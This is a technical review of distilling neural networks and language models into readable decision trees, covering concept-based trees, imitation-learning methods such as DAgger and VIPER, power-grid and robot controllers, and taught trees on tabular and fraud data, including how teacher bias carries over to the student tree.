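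The surveys of users provide only weak evidence in the tree's favor. In one, people saw three images and had to pick the one the model had misclassified. They succeeded in 237 of 600 attempts when shown the tree's path without its final step, and in 87 of 600 when shown heat maps of important pixels. Random guessing would succeed about 200 times, so the path helped only slightly. In another survey, which used very blurred images, 52% of answers agreed with the tree's prediction and 28% with the ordinary network's. Wan and colleagues count this as greater trust in the tree, but much of that trust was misplaced, because each model was right on only 30% of the images.

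### Turning images and text into named columns

*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds an ordinary decision tree that chooses a robot arm's next action from a camera image. To avoid questions about single pixels, the tree uses inputs such as "microwave door open" and "bread inside microwave".

A language model proposes the concepts, and people remove any that are ambiguous, irrelevant or impossible to see. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then marks each concept as true or false in each training image. A small trainable layer on top of a fixed image network learns to predict these marks as scores between 0 and 1. A tree with a maximum depth of seven then learns to predict an expert's actions from the scores for the current and previous steps. The vision-language model's marks are used only to train the layer that produces the tree's inputs.

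Wen and colleagues measured how much of a task each method got through before its first wrong choice:

| Task | Vision-language model choosing directly | Linear model on the same concepts | ConceptTree | Questions in the tree | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit and snacks | 43% | 100% | 95% | 8 | 3.2 |
| Heating bread | 68% | 80% | 85% | 13 | 3.8 |
| Cola and milk | 20% | 87% | 95% | 18 | 4.1 |
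| Making coffee | 5% | 18% | 37% | 55 | 5.8 |

The tree beat the linear model on three of the four tasks, so using a readable form sacrificed little performance here once the columns were good. The exception was Coffee, where the tree needed about 55 questions and still went wrong early, with large differences between training runs. Some other concept models pass difficult cases to a network, which leaves those decisions unexplained.

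When a ConceptTree robot makes a mistake, a person can trace it to one concept score. In one example, the bread was already in the microwave, but the score for that concept was 0.555, below the tree's threshold of 0.578, so the tree chose to open the microwave. Setting the score to 1 made the tree choose to close it instead, without retraining.

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for text, but takes its columns from inside the network it copies. Its teachers are language models trained to classify messages, for example as spam or as toxic. The Jacobian lens translates a model's internal state at each position in the text into scores for words. Each column stands for a word, such as "worse", and is on if that word is among the highest-scoring at any position. J-Miner keeps the words whose columns differ most between the classifier's two answers, then uses them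 to fit either a short logical rule or a scorecard that adds up weights.

Across six two-class tasks, one column matched 76.7% of the classifier's decisions, and a scorecard with 16 columns matched 88.8%. Scorecards that used 16 words from the text instead matched 71.7%. Logical rules with at most five conditions, which a person could redraw as small trees, matched 86% on average. Against the true labels, the 16-column scorecards averaged 86.3% accuracy and the original classifiers 92.0%.

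### Who checks the concept detectors

A tree that splits on concepts is only as readable as those concepts, and a network assigns their values. People reviewed ConceptTree's list of concepts, but the vision-language model provided the image labels. It labelled only the first image in each group of 50, and the other 49 received the same labels even if the scene had changed. The model was instructed to answer "false" when unsure, so a "false" label can mean uncertainty rather than the absence of the concept. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be unreliable for subtle visual details.

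Training can also change what a concept measures while its name stays the same. ConceptTree's detectors learn partly from the vision-language model's labels and partly from how well their scores predict the expert's next action. On the coffee task, giving the expert's actions more weight raised the completion rate from 44% to 80%, with trees up to ten levels deep. Wen and colleagues warn that too much weight can distort the concepts. A column named "cup empty" might then partly record what the expert was about to do.

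J-Miner's column names match the text even more loosely. A column's word appeared in the text only 9.8% of the times the column was on. In the message "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the column "amazing" came on at "soooo". A reader who took the name literally would conclude that the classifier had detected praise. The columns do have some connection to the classifier's behaviour. When Gao and colleagues deleted the words behind a rule's most influential column, the classifier's score moved in the predicted direction an average of 12 percentage points more often than when they deleted random words.

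A smaller network, trained to predict the 16 columns from the text, allows the rules to be used without the original classifier. With this network, the scorecards matched 91.1% of the classifier's decisions. Training the network to match those decisions as well raised the figure to 93.3%, but lowered the average F1 for the columns from 0.69 to 0.66. All 16 columns were correct for only 17% of texts. High accuracy on the final decisions therefore cannot show that the columns are predicted correctly.

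An organisation would have to test each detector separately, for instance by having staff label a few hundred new images without seeing the detector's output. The detectors need to be very accurate, because one wrong output can send a case down the wrong branch. If each detector is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all the outputs are right 81% of the time on a path of four questions and 74% of the time on a path of six.

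## Trees that copy a network acting over time

When a network steers a car or switches lines in a power grid, each action changes the situation in which it must choose the next one. This makes its task harder than screening loan applicants, where wrongly refusing one applicant doesn't change the next applicant's features. A network that chooses actions in this way is called a policy. It usually learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting its weights to increase its total reward. Policy distillation trains a simpler model, here a tree, to choose the same actions.

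The obvious method is to record the teacher acting and have CART learn the teacher's action in each recorded situation. But the records contain only situations the teacher reaches, so after a mistake, the tree may end up in a situation its training didn't cover. It is then more likely to make another mistake.

Suppose a car trip lasts 1,000 steps and the tree agrees with the teacher in 99.9% of recorded situations. If each mistake affects only its own step, the tree gets one step wrong per trip on average. If the first mistake puts the car in a ditch, the same agreement rate means that only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, of trips end safely, and the average trip loses 368 steps.

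Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a general limit on how much worse a student can do than its teacher. If the student errs with probability ε in the situations the teacher visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1, the student's total loss over T steps can exceed the teacher's by up to T²ε. Doubling the number of steps can therefore quadruple the excess loss.

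They saw the problem in two video games, using simple linear models as students. In a racing game, a student that learned from a human driver kept falling off the track no matter how many laps the human recorded, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the student often got stuck against obstacles. Its teacher, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the records never showed what to do right next to one.

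### Letting the tree act and asking the teacher

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. With a tree as the student, it works like this:

1. Let the teacher act, and record each situation and the action it chose.
2. Train a tree on these records.
3. Let the tree act, and record the situations it reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes.
4. Ask the teacher what it would do in each of these situations.
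5. Add the answers to all the earlier records and train a new tree.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several times, then keep the tree that does best in validation.

In the racing game, the student stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. A network is a convenient teacher for step 4 because it can label thousands of situations, which a human expert would find tedious. The situations come from playing the game, so they don't include the impossible combinations that artificial rows can contain.

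Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger can limit the extra loss to about uTε. Here ε is the error rate in situations that the students reach, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can quickly steer back to the middle of the road, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. If the wrong action puts the car in a ditch, u can be as large as T, and the limit is no better than before.

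The proof for DAgger relies on mathematical conditions that CART does not meet, so DAgger is a sensible way to train trees, but its guarantee does not apply to them. DAgger also requires running partly trained trees where their mistakes do no harm, usually in a simulator.

### Mistakes with different costs

DAgger gives every disagreement the same importance, which can waste a small tree's questions. To see why, let Q(s, a) be the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and letting the teacher act from then on, and let V(s) be Q(s, a) when a is the teacher's own action.

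Suppose a delivery robot makes trips of 100 steps and faces two tricky choices, each once per trip. At a fork, the left corridor is slightly shorter, so Q is 80 for left and 79 for right. At the top of a staircase, Q is 60 for turning and 10 for driving on. The tree has room for only one more question, so it can get only one of these choices right. It agrees with the teacher on 99% of steps either way, but a mistake at the staircase loses 50 points, compared with 1 at the fork.

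VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, adds a weight to DAgger:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

This weight is the loss from the worst possible action, which is 1 at the fork and 50 at the staircase. Before each round of training, VIPER draws a new sample from the records with probabilities proportional to these weights. The staircase then appears about 50 times as often as the fork, so CART uses its question there.

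Many policies output only action probabilities, so for them VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability as Q. If a network gives two actions probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the weight is 4.6, and if it gives both 0.5, the weight is 0. This weight measures how unequal the network's action probabilities are, which may not reflect how much reward a mistake would lose.

The weight also assumes the worst action, whichever one the tree would really take. The reward that a tree loses over a whole episode is exactly

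Σₜ E[V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, tree's action)],

where the situations sₜ are those that the tree itself reaches. Steps on which the tree agrees with the teacher add nothing to this sum, and a disagreement adds only what it costs. Bastani and colleagues construct an extreme case. One student disagrees with the teacher in a single situation and earns nothing, while another disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward.

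The main comparison used the video game Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as features instead of pixels. Scores run from −21 to 21, and the teacher always scored 21. VIPER matched it with a tree of 384 questions, whereas DAgger needed 3,983. A score of 20 took less than half as many questions with either method, 63 for VIPER and 1,729 for DAgger.

On cart-pole, the pole-balancing task, a VIPER tree with one question earned the maximum reward of 200. A method that trains a tree policy without an already trained teacher reached only 104 after 200,000 practice runs. The network controlling half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, was harder to copy. A tree with 4,878 questions earned 96% of that network's reward but was too large for a person to read in full.

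Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a computer could check; readability was secondary. They extracted a tree with 15 questions that played a simplified Pong perfectly in tests. A program that searches for proofs then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree would lose. The researchers examined the failure, added one question at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired tree never loses in their model of the game.

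*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that VIPER's trees are too large for people to work through by hand. *SPOT* (2025) favours training a tree directly for reward instead of from a teacher, so that the tree would not copy the teacher's mistakes.

### Agreement and reward can point in opposite directions

The spacecraft-landing experiment by Qian and colleagues shows that a student can agree with its teacher more often than another student does and still earn less reward. With one type of teacher, the tree chose the teacher's action in 78.0% of situations but earned only 45.6% of the teacher's reward, while logistic regression agreed in 73.0% of situations and earned 198.4% of the teacher's reward. Both students had learned only from situations that the teacher visited, so DAgger might have helped the tree, but the researchers did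 not try it. They recommend using reward as the main measure and agreement as a secondary check.

In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) proves that when the student is a list of logical rules, the reward it loses depends on how harmful its disagreements with the teacher are and how often the teacher visits the situations where they occur. On a small key-and-door puzzle, an upper limit on the lost reward based on this harm was typically about 13,700 times tighter than one that assumed every disagreement was as harmful as possible.

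The same paper shows that good agreement may not carry over to a new setting. Trees that used absolute grid coordinates solved a puzzle on the 8 × 8 grid where they learned it, but earned no reward on smaller or larger grids. Nine rules about relations between objects kept working at both sizes. As with a column for income minus spending, the choice of features mattered more than the form of the model.

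The amount of reward a tree loses also varies widely between tasks. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares networks with trees of limited size on ten control tasks. On most of the simpler tasks, the trees earned nearly as much as the networks they were trained to copy, such as 488 against 500 on cart-pole. One tree for a landing task earned more than its network, 233 against 149. But the tree earned only 5,023 against the network's 8,898 on half-cheetah, and 1,815 against 3,917 on a walking robot. The size limit was as high as 1,024, so even large trees can lose about half the reward when a task needs fine control of several joints.

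A tree can also have problems despite earning a good reward. The cart-pole tree in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 trials. However, it switched rapidly between extreme forces, while its teacher pushed smoothly. The rapid switching could wear out the motor on a real machine.

In the drone study, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, the trees stand in for the networks during verification. Better features raised their agreement with the networks from 78.2% to 97.9%. The researchers checked 18 properties on the trees, such as a collision risk below 1%, and 16 held. Since the networks would still fly the drones, they also simulated the networks and found that the safety figures differed by less than 0.6 percentage points.

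### Running a power grid

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) tested a tree on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. When a line nears its limit, a controller can relieve it by changing how equipment is connected inside a substation. The controller has 219 actions to choose from. The teacher was a network whose training had only partly converged.

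The researchers recorded situations where at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. For each, they sampled three actions from the network's probabilities, so the same situation could appear with different labels. They used CART to grow a tree with 100 leaves and a depth of 18.

In test situations, the tree picked the network's first choice 78.3% of the time and one of its top three 99.9% of the time. Two of the 219 actions dominated the network's choices, so a tree that learned little beyond those two could probably still score well on the top-three measure.

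The more useful test let each controller run the grid for 100 new episodes of up to three weeks, with a decision every five minutes:

| Controller | Mean reward | Mean steps survived (maximum 6,048) | Episodes lasting three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 1,821 | 1,584 | 3 |
| Network | 4,530 | 3,884 | 37 |
| Tree | 5,584 | 4,728 | 59 |
| Random forest | 5,581 | 4,728 | 59 |

The tree earned 23% more than the network it copied, so departing from the network's first choice in 21.7% of situations did no harm overall. The random forest matched the network's first choice only 63.3% of the time but performed as well as the tree. Ranking the two by their agreement with the network would have put the forest well behind the tree and would not have shown that either could beat the network.

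Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the tree outperformed the network partly because it always takes the same action in the same situation, whereas the network sometimes picks a worse action at random. They could have tested this by making the network always take its most probable action, but they report no such run. They also report no tree trained without the teacher, so the share of performance recovered by learning from it is unknown. A fully trained network might have beaten the tree.

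In one episode, the tree lasted the full three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, but a grid operator might not. The tree relies mainly on how equipment is connected, while the network relies mainly on how heavily the lines are loaded. The tree would therefore be a poor explanation of the network, and it might fail if a familiar layout came with unfamiliar loads.

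No operators used the tree or tried to read it. Dmitruka and Freivalds propose using it to make recommendations to staff, with separate safety checks. The tree's first few questions are about connections that an engineer would recognise, but the full tree has six times as many leaves as the largest tree in the reading experiments that reported accuracy.

### Choosing survey questions by hand

Psychologists who study drinking or mood often send people a questionnaire every day, and long questionnaires make people give up. *Active Feature Acquisition for Cost-Efficient Temporal Prediction with Reduced Participant Burden* (Qu, Kok and colleagues, 2026) starts with a network that chooses each person's questions for each occasion, balancing accurate forecasts against the number of questions. Its method, TREACT, replaces this network with one shallow tree per occasion. Each leaf contains either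 a list of questions to ask or an instruction to skip the occasion or stop. A research assistant could follow the printed trees by hand.

A tree must not depend on the answer to a question that was not asked, so Qu and colleagues fit the trees in order. The first tree uses only facts collected at enrolment. They apply it to the training data, hide the answers to any questions it would not have selected, and fit the second tree to the remaining data. They repeat this for each later tree.

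Like DAgger, this method trains each tree on histories that the earlier trees produced. But the labels come from the network's own run through the data, and the researchers do not rerun the network on the tree's history. A label may therefore depend on an answer that is missing from the tree's history.

In a simulation with eight occasions, the useful questions depended on which of three groups a person belonged to. Trees of depth two performed almost as well as the network, with an AUC of 0.968 against 0.969, and used an average of 18.47 questions against 18.42. However, the researchers had designed the problem to have a simple rule that the trees could find.

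The real data came from daily surveys of 204 young adults, and the task was to forecast whether they drank alcohol. The researchers divided the surveys into ten-day windows and the daily questions into 31 groups, each with a cost of 1. Ten trees of depth three reached an AUC of 0.750 at an average cost of 42.7, compared with at least 310 for asking every question every day. The network forecast better at the same cost, but the trees beat random choice and a fixed list of questions at most costs.

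The questions can be chosen by hand, but the forecasts still come from a second network. The survey answers already existed, so no participant received questions chosen by the trees, and no research assistant has tried the protocol.

### A tree that takes over from a language model

In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, 2026), the tree works alongside its teacher, the language model GPT-6 Luna. The grid and survey teachers, by contrast, had finished their work before the trees went into use. The paper's simulated warehouse robot has a controller that steers well but can freeze in front of an obstacle missing from its map. Every two seconds, a supervisor reads a status report and decides what the robot should do, such as carry on, wait, plan a new route or call a person.

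The tree starts empty and grows during use:

1. A program sorts the report into 13 simple features, such as whether the robot has stopped and what blocks its route.
2. If a trusted rule in the tree covers the situation, the tree answers. Otherwise the language model does, and its answer becomes a new rule.
3. A rule becomes trusted once the model has given the same answer in two separate episodes.
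4. If the model contradicts a rule, the program splits the rule at the first feature that distinguishes the two situations.
5. After each episode, the simulator replays it without one of the supervisor's interventions, to find out whether that intervention was needed.
6. The program retires a rule after ten of its interventions prove unnecessary or harmful, provided that at most about one in ten was needed.

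Replay identifies mistaken rules that appear to work. The model's first rule for pedestrians was to wait, and the robot nearly always got moving again afterwards. Replays showed that the pedestrians would have cleared the route anyway, and the program dropped the rule in the sixth episode of every run.

Over 200 practice layouts, calls to the language model fell from 1.8 per episode in the first 25 episodes to 0.1 in the last 25. Ceder and colleagues then tested the tree without the language model on 20 new layouts where the controller alone always failed. Success meant reaching the goal, or calling a person if there was no way through. The tree succeeded on 18.3 layouts on average over three runs, the language model on 16.3, and rules written by the researchers on 18.

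The tree therefore did no worse than its teacher, and it answered much faster, in about six millionths of a second compared with 1.5 seconds. Speed may explain part of its lead, because the model's reports were already out of date by the time it answered. Replay probably explains little of the lead, since trees grown without it also succeeded on 18 of these layouts. Replay helped more on the practice layouts, where the full method succeeded on 198 of 200 and plain distillation on 192.

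The success rate does not account for unnecessary interventions. Only 41% of the interventions the learning system ordered were needed, compared with 67% for the handwritten rules. The language model sometimes taught a retired rule again when the same situation returned. Ceder and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real robot, where nobody can replay an episode exactly to check whether waiting was necessary.

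## How much accuracy a taught tree recovers

Biehler and colleagues at BPCE grew plain trees for comparison at every depth they tested, on public data and the bank's own, whereas Dmitruka and Freivalds had no plain tree for comparison. The taught trees recovered anywhere from almost none to almost all of the network's accuracy advantage over the plain trees, but some of the largest gains shrink when the comparison is fairer to the plain tree.

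### Three public data sets

Every teacher was a small neural network, and every student was a CART tree with a maximum depth between 4 and 12. Each leaf had to hold at least 40 training rows, or 20 for the MNIST digits. The researchers compared plain trees with five variations on soft targets and with ProfWeight, which weights the rows using the network's hidden layers. They report averages over ten random splits of each data set.

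On Connect-4, where the network was 81.5% accurate, ProfWeight gave the best tree at all nine depths:

| Depth | Plain tree | Ordinary soft targets | ProfWeight | Share recovered by ProfWeight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.1% | 66.9% | 69.4% | 16% |
| 6 | 69.9% | 69.4% | 71.9% | 17% |
| 8 | 70.2% | 70.1% | 73.2% | 27% |
| 10 | 70.9% | 71.5% | 74.1% | 30% |
| 12 | 71.4% | 72.3% | 74.7% | 32% |

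The tree that recovered about a third is therefore too large for most people to read in full. At depth 4, the recovered share is half as large. But the teacher made smaller trees possible. The ProfWeight tree of depth 6, with at most 64 leaves, was slightly more accurate than the plain tree of depth 12, which could have more than 1,300 leaves even with 40 rows in each.

A student trained on ordinary soft targets did worse than the plain tree at four of the nine depths. Mixing the recorded outcomes back in brought it to within 0.7 points of ProfWeight. Training on logits gained less than half a point here, compared with about 3 points at depths 8 to 10 for Liu and colleagues. Their teacher was 5 points more accurate than BPCE's, which may explain some of the difference.

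Teaching the tree gave almost no benefit on the digits. At depth 12 the best student was 86.4% accurate, the plain tree 85.8% and the network 97.1%, so the student recovered about a twentieth of the gap between the plain tree and the network. Even that gain may be luck, because all ten runs seem to have used the same split. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.0 for nearly every tree, but accuracies on ten different test sets of 10,000 images should vary by about 0.35 points through chance alone.

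On the Adult dataset, the researchers used F1 because only about 24% of people earn more than $50,000. Probability shift, which swaps the teacher network's probabilities where it was wrong, raised the tree's F1 by 1.6 to 3.1 points, depending on depth. The paper reports an F1 of 85.5% for the teacher, which would put a tree at depth 12 nearly 19 points behind.

The network's F1 of 85.5% looks like an accuracy. A model with that F1 would be wrong about 8% of people if it found every high earner, and fewer if it missed some, so its accuracy would be at least 92%. Li and colleagues' best trees reached an accuracy of only 86.2% on Adult. If 85.5% is the accuracy, the network's F1 is at most 77%, and the best student at depth 12 recovered at least a fifth of the network's lead. If the network also missed 38% of high earners, its F1 was about 67%, lower than the student's 68.8%.

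### Card fraud

Fraudsters change their methods, so the researchers kept only five months of payments, from November 2016 to March 2017, at one French online transport retailer. About 700 of the just over a million payments were fraudulent. The researchers trained on the first three months, validated on the fourth and tested on the fifth.

The score is a modified F1. It measures precision in payments, because each false alarm requires one call to a customer, and recall in euros, because missing a large fraud costs more than missing a small one. The network scored 0.412.

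They also tried resampling, which needs no teacher. Undersampling drops some legitimate payments from the training data, and oversampling adds fraudulent ones. Both raised the share of fraud from 0.07% to 0.2%.

| Depth | Plain tree | Better of the two resampled trees | Soft targets | Share recovered by soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.301 | 0.398 | 0.404 | 93% |
| 7 | 0.260 | 0.353 | 0.407 | 97% |
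| 10 | 0.251 | 0.263 | 0.408 | 98% |

These are the highest recovered shares in the study, but the plain tree is a weak baseline. It flags a payment only if more than half of the training payments in the same leaf were fraudulent. Oversampling roughly triples the weight of each fraud, so a leaf needs a true fraud rate of only about 26% for its payments to be flagged. At depth 4, oversampling alone closed 87% of the gap to the network, and adding soft targets raised the tree's score by only 0.006.

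The oversampled tree of depth 4 caught 31.5% of fraud by value, and the student caught 32.9%. The scores imply that 54% of the oversampled tree's alarms were correct, compared with 52% of the student's. The test month probably held fewer than 200 frauds, and the comparison used only one train-test split, so a few large payments could reverse a difference this small.

The student's lead over resampling is larger at depth 7, mainly because the resampled trees got worse as they grew. A bank would choose the depth using its validation month and would probably not deploy the deeper resampled trees. At each method's best depth, resampling scores 0.398 and the student scores 0.408.

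Soft targets made the tree much less sensitive to its maximum depth. The student scored between 0.404 and 0.408 at every depth from 4 to 10, while the plain tree's score fell as depth increased. With so few frauds to learn from, the plain tree probably overfitted, and training on the network's probabilities prevented this in the student. This is useful for BPCE because a tree with at most 16 leaves came within 0.008 of the network's score.

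### Losses on defaulted accounts

Loss given default is the share of a defaulted account that the bank fails to recover. BPCE had 890,000 defaulted accounts with known losses and 5.8 million solvent accounts without known losses. The network labelled the solvent accounts, and the researchers added enough of them to enlarge the labelled set by a quarter. They tested the trees only on real losses.

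The mean squared error did not improve at any depth, but the errors were distributed differently. At depth 7, the share of predictions within 5 percentage points of the true loss rose from 27.6% to 34.7%, while the share within 20 points fell from 93.6% to 89.2%. The student made more very small errors and more large ones, which can cancel out in the mean squared error. For example, errors of 10 and 10 points on two accounts give about the same mean squared error as errors of 0 and 14.

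Biehler and colleagues also report that the student's leaves group accounts with more similar losses, which regulators want from such a model. This is convincing only if the calculation excludes the rows that the network labelled, because a network's predictions vary less than real losses and would make the losses within a leaf look more similar.

They had first tried the method on public data, predicting how long a graphics processor takes to multiply matrices. They kept the labels of 3,866 training rows, hid nearly all the others, and added 11,838 rows labelled by the network. The student's mean squared error was 56% lower than the plain tree's at depth 7 and 69% lower at depth 8.

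Both trees needed at least 40 rows in every leaf, which gave the student an advantage unrelated to the quality of the network's labels. The student had more training rows, so it could grow up to 392 leaves, while the plain tree could grow at most 96. The plain tree's error stopped falling at about depth 6, and the student's at depth 8. Lowering the plain tree's minimum to ten rows would have let both trees grow to about the same size, but the researchers did not try this. They also appear to have used the test error to choose how many rows to add, since they set aside no validation rows for this data set.

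### CART with a tabular foundation model as teacher

BPCE's networks learned each task from scratch. TabPFN is pretrained on a huge number of synthetic tables, so it should help most when real rows are scarce. *MotherTree* tests this on 64 classification tasks, with 100 to 1,000 training rows and a maximum tree depth of 5.

The taught CART trees learned from the original rows plus a copy of each row, with the copy's label drawn at random according to TabPFN's probabilities. The table shows the average AUC on 30 two-class tasks from the TabArena benchmark. The last two columns show results for trees that a network generated directly.

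| Training rows | Plain CART | CART taught by TabPFN | MotherTree | MotherTree, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.647 | 0.634 | 0.668 | 0.663 |
| 200 | 0.670 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.680 |
| 400 | 0.697 | 0.690 | 0.712 | 0.701 |
| 800 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.724 | 0.723 |
| 1,000 | 0.731 | 0.738 | 0.722 | 0.728 |

With 400 rows or fewer, teaching made CART slightly worse. With 1,000 rows, the taught tree had the best average rank of all the methods across both of the paper's benchmarks, but its AUC in this table is only 0.007 higher than the plain tree's. The paper doesn't report TabPFN's scores on these tasks, so we can't calculate what share of the lost accuracy the taught tree recovers.

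The random labels may have caused the poor results on small samples by adding noise. Leakage is another possible cause. The paper describes no out-of-fold step, and if TabPFN labelled rows that were already in its input, nearly every copy would have received its original label. Exact copies do not change which split CART chooses, but they weaken any minimum leaf size. A leaf that must hold five rows then needs only three different cases, so the tree can overfit more easily.

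Searching for an optimal tree did not help on these small samples either. DL85, a program that does this, scored 0.604 with 200 rows, well below plain CART. It looked for the depth-5 tree that best fitted the training rows and did not tune the tree's size, so it probably overfitted too.

### A network that writes the tree

MotherTree itself does not label anything. It is a network that reads a table of labelled rows and outputs a complete tree, with a feature and threshold for each of 31 questions and class probabilities for each of 32 leaves. It works in four stages:

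1. The network turns each row and its label into a list of numbers, comparing rows with one another as it does so.
2. It averages these lists within each class and joins the averages into one summary of the table.
3. From the summary it produces a description of every question and leaf. Each description can draw on the questions above it in the tree but not on those in other branches.
4. It converts the descriptions into features, thresholds and probabilities, then replaces the probabilities with the real class shares among the training rows in each leaf.

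The researchers trained the network on synthetic tables without example trees, adjusting its weights whenever the trees it produced predicted badly. Because yes/no choices have no useful gradient, they used an approximate one that treats each choice as if it were smooth. Training took 86 hours on four graphics processors, but the finished network produces a tree for a new table in about a fifth of a second. The tree can then be used without the network.

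With 200 rows, its trees beat plain CART by 0.022 on TabArena's two-class tasks. On the eight TabArena tasks with more classes, they scored 0.698, well below CART's 0.779. The tuned version starts from the tree and adjusts all its questions and leaves by gradient descent on the new table's rows. Tuning raised the score on those eight tasks to 0.757, still below CART.

The researchers also tested versions of exclusive-or with up to five features, adding decoy columns that each agreed with the label slightly more often than chance. CART tends to use its questions on the decoys. Tuned MotherTree trees were less affected by the decoys than trees from most other methods, which suggests that the network had learned something about searching for trees. With five features, though, the methods that adjust trees by gradient descent were less accurate than CART even without decoys.

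MotherTree is therefore a reasonable option for a small table with two classes. It always produces a full tree of depth 5, even when a smaller one would do, so a reader may have to work through questions that don't affect the prediction.

### Why 99% retention can mean little

Much higher figures come from students that nobody can read. In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data*, students built with LightGBM kept about 99% of their teachers' AUC on 16 two-class medical data sets. A companion study by Tanna and colleagues covered 153 data sets of all kinds. Measuring both from the untaught version of the same student gives a more modest picture:

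| Teacher and student | Untaught student | Taught student | Teacher | Retained | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX and LightGBM, health data | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.875 | 99% | 55% |
| TabICLv2 and XGBoost, 153 data sets | 0.872 | 0.882 | 0.908 | 97% | 28% |

LimiX and TabICLv2 are tabular foundation models like TabPFN. Each student combines up to 300 trees of depth 6, with up to 19,200 leaves in total. The recovered shares are respectable, but they are weak evidence of how much one small tree could recover.

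On the health data, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.857 without a teacher, which is 98% of LimiX's AUC. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so a clinician can read it as a scorecard if there are few features. A hospital that adopted the taught ensemble instead would gain 0.008 in AUC but lose a model that people can check by hand.

Tanna and colleagues found that a better teacher always produced a better XGBoost student, but when the students were small neural networks, the second-best teacher produced slightly better ones than the best teacher did. Taught XGBoost beat CatBoost, the strongest untaught ensemble, on only 51% of the data sets, though its wins were about twice as large as its losses. Its average lead was 0.011 on data sets with 21 features or fewer and 0.001 on the rest. This is mildly encouraging for readable trees, which are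 usually used on tables with few columns.

Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, use the teacher, TabPFN, only to find which features affect the prediction jointly, beyond the sum of their separate effects. They mask different combinations of features in TabPFN's input and record how its predictions change. They then add terms for the few combinations that turn up most often to a different kind of student, an explainable boosting machine, which otherwise adds up one curve per feature.

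They ranked six models by average error on a collection of small regression data sets. TabPFN had a mean rank of 1.6, the boosting machine with four added terms had 2.3, and an ordinary decision tree had 4.8, the worst of the six. Ranks do not show how large the differences in error were, and the comparison included no taught tree. The result still supports the earlier finding by Billa and colleagues that additive models suit numerical targets better than trees. An organisation with a good teacher and no need for a tree may do better to teach an additive model.

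### Errors and bias from the teacher

A weak teacher can produce a weak student. One of Tanna and colleagues' data sets, which has 1,558 features, is for predicting whether an image on a web page is an advertisement. The teacher had an AUC of 0.972, no better than CatBoost's 0.978, and the taught student had only 0.950. Comparing the teacher with a good untaught model first would have shown that distillation had no benefit to offer on this data set.

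The transfer method can also fail. On a kidney disease data set with three classes, TabPFN scored 0.985 and its LightGBM student scored 0.749. The health study attributes this gap to how it converted probabilities for three or more classes into regression targets, and advises treating that part of its method as experimental.

Averaging over the training examples in a leaf reduces random noise, but not an error that the teacher network makes about all of them. Suppose 200 training applicants reach a leaf, each with a true default probability of 0.45. A tree trained on their recorded outcomes has about a 7% chance of wrongly refusing them. If the network puts their risk at 0.55, which is 0.10 too high, a tree trained on its predictions will always refuse them.

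If those applicants mostly belong to one ethnic group or live in one district, the error becomes discrimination. Removing the ethnicity or district column from the tree might not prevent it. If the teacher used that column, its probabilities already reflect it, and CART may split on other columns that reproduce the pattern. A lender that isn't allowed to use a feature in the tree should keep it out of the teacher as well, and should still check for columns that act as proxies for it.

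The health study measured two gaps between groups of patients, such as men and women, on eight data sets. One is the difference in how often the model predicts the condition. The other is the difference in error rates, which matters more if the groups differ in how often they have the condition. On average, these gaps were slightly smaller (by 0.013 and 0.014) for LightGBM students than for their teachers. Small neural networks taught in the same way narrowed the gap in predictions by 0.034 but widened the gap in error rates by 0.041.

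Whether teaching made the model fairer depended on the teacher. An untaught LightGBM model had an error gap of 0.167. The student of TabPFN 2.6 reduced this to 0.125, which was also below its teacher's gap of 0.144, so teaching made the model fairer by this measure. Orion-MSP had a gap of 0.202 and its student 0.173, slightly worse than the untaught model. The study included no single trees, and its results may not hold for other patients or groups.

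A validator who reads the tree may notice a suspicious question, but also needs to compare the student's errors with the plain tree's, group by group, on recorded outcomes. Fidelity can't replace this comparison, because copying the network's bias also raises it. Recorded outcomes can themselves be biased, for example where police arrest some groups more readily than others, and both trees may then look fairer than they are.

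### Trees that pass difficult cases to the network

If a small tree cannot reproduce everything the network has learned, an organisation can keep both. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026), each leaf answers yes, no or "defer", which passes the case to a black-box model. The tree determines which cases to defer, so people can read that rule too. When the tree answers yes or no, its path is the actual reason for the decision, not a surrogate model's approximation.

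The organisation sets a price λ for deferring one case, measured in errors. A leaf defers if

black box's error rate in the leaf + λ < tree's error rate in the leaf.

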